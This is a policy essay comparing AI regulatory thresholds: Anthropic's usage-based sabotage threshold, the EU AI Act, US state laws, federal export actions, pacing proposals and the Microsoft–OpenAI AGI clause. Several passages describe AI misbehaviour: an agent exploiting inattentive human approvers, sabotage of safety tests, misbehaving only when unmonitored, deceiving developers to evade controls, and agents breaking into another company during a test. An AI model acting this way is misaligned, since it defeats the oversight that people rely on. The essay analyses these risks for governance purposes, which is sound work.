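Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage, deliberately or not, that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on the job a company gives a model, so the company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility. For now, Anthropic expects this threshold to matter most inside major AI companies, though it may later apply to systems in government.

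In the February risk report, Anthropic says it would consider this kind of harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything they did. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The cases differ in ability as well as oversight, so they do not isolate the effect of the job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August comes closer to isolating it, arguing that, for several kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside customers' use than from the company's internal use.

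At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its AI will not commit such sabotage. At first, the argument may be that the model is not capable enough. As that becomes harder to defend, the developer would add code review, monitoring, restrictions on what the AI can access, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive. Anthropic itself commits to less. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices whatever its competitors do.

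The wording leaves much to judgement, since "highly", "extensive" and "moderate" are not quantified. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Reliance also grows gradually, so there may be no launch to prompt a decision. However, outsiders could check much of the evidence. An auditor does not have to measure an agent's intelligence to find out which systems it can change and how much of its work is used without anyone reading it.

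### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company has a model at Level 2, Competent, on the scale of Morris and colleagues. It offers the model to the public as a chat assistant, gives its engineers a coding agent that asks before consequential actions, and runs an unattended agent that does AI research. The model makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000 in every job. The number of mistakes that cause damage is

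damaging mistakes = actions × error rate × share that nobody catches in time

All the figures here are invented:

| | Chat assistant | Coding agent with approvals | Unattended research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of AGI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User's role | Operator | Approver | Observer |
| What it can change | Nothing directly | The company's software | Experiments, training data, safety tests |
| Actions a month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
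| Serious mistakes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Share caught in time | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Damaging mistakes | 1 | 3 | 90 |

The research agent causes 90 times as many damaging mistakes as the chat assistant, although both use the same model at the same level. Its mistakes may also be worse, because a faulty safety test could lead the company to trust a dangerous successor model. The research agent is also the most likely of the three deployments to cross Anthropic's usage threshold.

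Responsibility changes too. The chat assistant's users decide whether to act on its answers, though the developer is still responsible for preventing it from giving weapons instructions. With the coding agent, the engineer who clicks "approve" is the obvious person to blame, but the employer decides how many requests each engineer handles, and the developer decides how clearly each request explains the risk. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve actions without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. If the engineer's catch rate fell from 70% to 20%, damaging mistakes would rise from three to eight a month. Nobody approves the research agent's individual actions, so responsibility falls on whoever gave it access and decided to leave it unattended.

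The European think tank interface argues that legal responsibility should shift from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, and cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a parallel. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* uses the same Act to illustrate how an autonomy scale for agents could help allocate liability. However, a carmaker decides what its feature can do, while a business customer may be able to turn off an agent's approvals or connect it to the payroll. It would be unfair to hold the developer solely responsible for autonomy that the customer added.

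The chat assistant, however, poses the greater risk of deliberate misuse, because any stranger can question it, while only staff can instruct the research agent. Filters against weapons advice therefore matter most for the chat assistant, and isolation and monitoring matter most for the research agent.

Safeguards can also differ between deployments without the public knowing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months ending in April 2026. A regulator who tested only the public product would not have found this.

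### Which lessons carry over

Stating the conditions of use is the lesson that carries over best. An AI model's level is a poor guide to risk without details of its tools, access and supervision, just as a driving level is a poor guide without an operational design domain. The most serious objection is that anyone who steals or downloads the model's weights can escape deployment limits by giving the model any tools and removing every approval step. Rules for deployments therefore cannot replace capability thresholds. Such rules could also overwhelm the certifying body, because companies constantly change their agents' prompts and tools. Requiring certificates only for agents that could do serious damage would make the work more manageable.

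Experience with drivers and pilots suggests that regulators should also test whether human supervision works. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using AI agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. An engineer reviewing code usually has far longer to react than a driver, so findings about late braking do not apply directly. The engineer is more likely to have too much to review. Handling 200 approvals a day at two minutes each would take almost seven hours.

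Outside certification is also worth carrying over to AI, given California's difficulties with levels that manufacturers assign themselves. It will be harder to apply because anyone can film a car on a public road, but an AI company can run an agent inside its own network for months. Inspectors would need access to the company's logs.

The assumption that human control makes a machine safer holds for accidents and misaligned behaviour, but not for misuse. Vetting everyone who uses a chatbot to screen out malicious users would be impractical, although Anthropic does manually vet users whom it exempts from its biological and chemical filters.

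Numerical limits on catastrophic failure do not carry over to AI for now. AI agents perform enough actions for companies to measure common failures, such as deleted files or mistaken payments, and regulators could set limits on those. But companies can't estimate the rate of sabotage from the rate of deleted files, because an agent might commit sabotage only when nobody is watching.

AGI levels could realistically work as the driving levels did for discussing progress, which requires only a shared vocabulary. They are not a realistic basis for assigning duties, because an AGI level does not specify who must supervise an AI system.

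## What current laws and contracts use as thresholds

The EU's AI Act and the new state laws in California and New York use broad measures, mostly training compute, to decide which models and companies they cover, and then require those companies to deal with particular dangers. None of these laws sorts models into levels of generality or defines AGI. The best-known rule that did depend on AGI was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. For years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

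### The EU AI Act, from generality to named dangers

The AI Act begins with generality, defining a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act has no test for significant generality, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Breadth still matters, because a model above that figure falls outside the definition if it only transcribes speech.

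Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The main criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This criterion is based on a model's overall performance relative to its competitors, not on any specific danger.

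The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

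Specific dangers appear only at the last step, in a 2025 code of practice. Companies that sign it must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and define risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. Signing is voluntary, and providers may use other means to show that they comply with the Act.

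| Element | Indicator | Function |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Generality, with 10^23 operations as a guide | Scope condition |
| Systemic risk | High-impact capabilities | Scope condition for the stricter duties |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Scope condition, and duty trigger for notifying the Commission |
| Risk tiers under the code | Specific dangerous capabilities | Duty trigger for safeguards |

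The definition of high-impact capabilities and the compute figure will diverge. The definition moves with the leading models, so a model could stop meeting it because its rivals had improved, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before. The compute figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it, and covers more models each year. The fixed figure has a safety advantage in this respect, because a model above it stays covered when competitors release better ones.

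The Act is weakest before a model's release. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the Commission gains the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws use a higher compute figure and add a revenue test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

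| Element | California | New York, as amended | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same | Scope condition |
| Revenue in the previous year | More than $500 million | The same | Scope condition for the heavier duties |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same (100 people in the bill that legislators first passed) | Scope condition for the risks a company must address |
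| Serious safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Duty trigger |
| Dangerous capabilities | The company sets its own thresholds | The same | Duty trigger |

In California, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. A developer above both must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send summaries to the state of any catastrophic risk it finds in its internal use of models. That last duty covers AI systems that do research inside a company, which a law that applied only to released models would not.

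The harm figure matters even if nobody dies, because it defines the risks that a framework must cover. It applies only to harm from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that escapes its developer's control. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition, because no single fraud exceeds $1 billion. A $5 billion cyberattack might also fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model throughout, since a human would be overseeing it.

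SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them, so the most important triggers are not in the statute. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in July 2026, which the law allows as long as the company explains the change.

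Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform later, firmer rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It reports that Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

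One of California's incident triggers concerns behaviour instead of capability. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They need not report deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exception will cause arguments about cases like the one in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would attack another company.

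### What a compute figure catches

The main defence of compute as a legal proxy is that small developers can't afford enough of it to come within the law. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

| Cut-off | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU guide to general-purpose models) | 69,000 | $140,000 |
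| 10^25 (EU systemic risk) | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | 69 million | $140 million |

These costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded university group might be able to afford the lowest figure, but hardly any could afford the highest. A medium-sized company could afford the EU's middle figure.

This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the figure Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of a given training run falls tenfold in about seven years (2.1 × log₂ 10). A run large enough to count under California's law would then cost $14 million. The state's revenue test would still spare small companies from the heavier duties, but it would also spare a start-up that has billions of dollars from investors and no revenue, however powerful its model.

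The case against compute rests mostly on the models it misses. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each piece of text), and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers usually estimate training compute for such models as

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

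which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a third of the EU's figure for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model competed with some of the best of its time.

Later methods make such misses more likely. Reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include this extra computation. Distillation cheaply transfers much of a large model's skill to a small one. New York's legislators tried to cover distillation in the first version of their bill.

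These laws mostly use compute as a first filter. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, but a developer below the threshold has no duty to look for danger. The Commission can partly correct this by designating models below the EU's threshold as covered. California has no such power over individual models, though its technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027. Ziosi says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape how California's law works.

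### Federal practice without a published threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, targets a specific danger, the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies must then design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The government can get access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release.

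The benchmark determines which models are covered based on one dangerous capability, so the federal approach is closer in design to a capability threshold than the state laws are. But the public cannot see where the cut-off lies. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework for "covered frontier models" in early August and declined to publish it.

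The one advantage of secrecy is that companies cannot train a model to do badly on questions they have never seen. Governments could keep that advantage by hiding only the questions and publishing the cut-off and the procedure. A company that doesn't know the cut-off can't prepare safeguards before its model reaches it, and allowing that preparation was the main reason for writing thresholds in advance. Secrecy about the cut-off and procedure also prevents anyone outside government from checking that officials treat rival companies alike.

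The two main interventions of June 2026 had no published threshold either. On 12 June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Access returned on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, under pressure from the administration.

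According to Techdirt, the government acted against Anthropic after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, alerted officials to a jailbreak. If so, officials were responding to the failure of a safeguard as well as to what the models could do. That was reasonable, because Fable 5 was the public version of a model with serious hacking ability, and Anthropic considered it fit for release because of its restrictions. But no published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to prompt action, or whether the same flaw in another company's model would bring the same result.

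People disagree about whether the framework is voluntary in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary system of preapproval, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, which is well to its left, reached much the same conclusion. But Constantin notes that the framework expressly disclaims any power of preclearance, and the government used export controls, a separate power, against Anthropic.

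The critics have the stronger argument. A company that has watched the government force a competitor's product off the market has a strong reason to participate, even if the order calls the process voluntary. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This approach lets the government respond quickly to a danger nobody had listed, but companies can't plan for it.

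### Proposals to act on a general level

Some proposals would go further and restrict systems because they are highly capable overall. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that could pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

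A court would struggle to apply "most domains" and "potentially". That matters less in this bill because the duty to submit a model for federal testing applies above 10^26 operations, and testers use the definition to know what to look for. Under a ban on superintelligence, a court would have to use the same words to decide whether a company had broken the law, and it might be impossible to tell before someone had built the system.

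A ban on automated AI research has a similar boundary problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Both are already ordinary work at AI companies. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new regulation, doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything specific, but finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one.

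In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these definitions by proposing to regulate things an auditor can count. They call their four options tentative. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

| Option | Indicator | What auditors would check |
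|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement in leading models | For example, that all computing power goes to serving outside users |
| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% for outside users and 25% for safety work done in public | Allocation records, published code and results |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Time since a model finished training, perhaps nine months | Training dates and records of use |
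| Maximum risk | For example, less than 1% existential risk per month | Independent risk assessments |

Under the second option, officials would track general capability with a measure such as Epoch AI's index, preferably with some private tests, and adjust the required shares if progress was too fast or too slow. An imprecise measure suits this use because an error would change the size of an allocation rather than determine whether a model was legal. The example shares are still severe, because they leave only 5% of computing power for everything else. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 for private research on better models.

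The third option targets automated AI research. Part of it would be easy to enforce, because an auditor can establish when a model finished training. If the best score on Epoch's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a nine-month delay would hold research models about 10.5 points behind the newest ones. Enforcing the other half of the rule would raise Lorica's difficult cases again, because someone has to decide which uses count as AI research, and a company could label its coding agents as product development.

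Lorica also doubts a related proposal to require companies to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Customers may never give the model the access to training systems that makes internal use dangerous, so a few months of public use without incident would be weak evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues' version is meant instead to slow development and delay the point at which models capable of sabotaging research are in a position to do so.

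Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best in principle, although it would be hard to carry out well. The example risk of 1% a month would add up to about 11% a year (1 − 0.99^12) if it were the same every month, so it is less cautious than it may sound. Assessors would also have to estimate the risk without any failure records.

Microsoft has proposed a scope condition close to the EU's. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release because their abilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. It also calls for a debate about whether the law should prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. The proposal therefore uses a model's general level to decide whether officials examine it and specific capabilities to decide what to forbid, which makes it easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence.

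### The AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used AGI as a threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI described the arrangement as a licence for some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The companies then needed to know what would count as AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work or who decides. Willison relays a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement instead set the threshold as OpenAI having systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

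The reported profit test would have been harder to apply than it looks. It depended on whether systems were able to generate the money, so someone would have had to forecast sales before OpenAI made them. The result would also have depended on prices and competitors. A narrow system that designed very profitable medicines might have passed more easily than a far more general one that OpenAI gave away.

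In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This was an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft to lose. OpenAI's announcement did not identify the experts or state the definition they would apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

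They rewrote the terms on 27 April 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | No separate term announced |
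| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", with a cap on the total |
| Cloud services | Microsoft's Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI may serve all its products through any cloud provider |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its words about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge read them the same way. A remark by OpenAI's president in September, described below, supports this reading. Under the published terms, a declaration of AGI would no longer change Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments.

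In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI. That total includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, but Microsoft's annual report does not separate them from OpenAI's cloud purchases, so it doesn't show how much a declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI.

The 2025 agreement also contained a compute threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it achieved, the resulting models had to stay within compute limits much larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Lawyers could apply those limits by counting operations, without first defining AGI.

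The clause is a limited precedent for safety law because it governed ownership and payments and required no safeguards once the threshold was crossed. Businesses may also drop a term for reasons unrelated to its clarity. Even so, two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake went through at least two definitions and an expert panel in seven years, then agreed on payments that end on a set date. A regulator would also struggle to define the threshold, with many more companies involved and less goodwill.

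### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the subject again on 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. It also reported that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin quotes him as adding, "I think we're there."

This was not a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) cites an account in The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No formal declaration by OpenAI is on record in the three months since, and the process for sending such a declaration to a panel appears to have ended with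 the April agreement.

Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Brockman may instead have been giving his honest opinion, and his answer about the contract was accurate as far as the public terms show. Either way, his remark changed no legal duty in Europe or the American states, because none of their laws currently refers to AGI.

The evidence on Astra would not have been enough for a panel to decide whether it was AGI. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar problems, and 97.6% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, on which several Claude models did better. None of these scores measures whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires.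 According to Constantin, OpenAI now defines AGI differently, as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

### GPT-6 Astra under each rule

Astra's training compute matters for three of these laws, but OpenAI has not published it as a number of operations. OpenAI has disclosed that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, passing the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about three days and the American states' threshold in about 29. The site's newer chips are probably faster, and a run of this kind normally lasts weeks or months, so Astra very likely exceeds both thresholds.

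The table covers the version released in September 2026. It includes OpenAI's own framework for comparison, along with two ideas that are not law.

| Rule | What is known | What follows | What outsiders cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Astra formats contracts, writes software and does scientific work | It meets the definition | Nothing that would change the result |
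| EU, systemic risk | It very likely took more than 10^25 operations | The Act presumes systemic risk, and OpenAI must notify the Commission | The exact number of operations |
| EU code of practice | OpenAI signed the code. It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity and found it harder to monitor | OpenAI must assess cyberattacks and loss of control, among other risks | Whether the Commission finds the assessment adequate |
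| California's SB 53 | Astra very likely took more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million | The heavier duties apply, under thresholds that OpenAI wrote | The exact number of operations, and what OpenAI reports to the state in confidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same facts apply | Similar duties begin on 1 January 2027 | How the state will enforce them |
| Illinois law | It covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | OpenAI should expect duties of the same kind | How the state will enforce them |
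| Executive Order 14409 | The government reviewed Astra before release. Brockman said it asked for no changes | OpenAI could release the model, without any formal clearance | Astra's score on the classified benchmark, and the cut-off |
| US export controls | The government used them against two Anthropic models in June | They did not stop Astra's release | What would lead officials to use them |
| OpenAI's own framework | Critical for cybersecurity, below High for self-improvement | Strict controls on hacking ability, during development as well as after release | Whether an independent assessor would agree with either rating |
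| Nine-month limit on research models (proposal) | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September | If training ended in August 2026, Astra could not help with AI research before May 2027 | When training ended, and which uses would count as research |
| Ban on superintelligence (proposal) | Astra leads on some tests and trails on others | No clear verdict | Whether it matches people in "most domains" |
| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement | Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and revenue sharing no longer depends on it | The payments continue until 2030, up to the cap | Whether the 2025 panel would have agreed with him |
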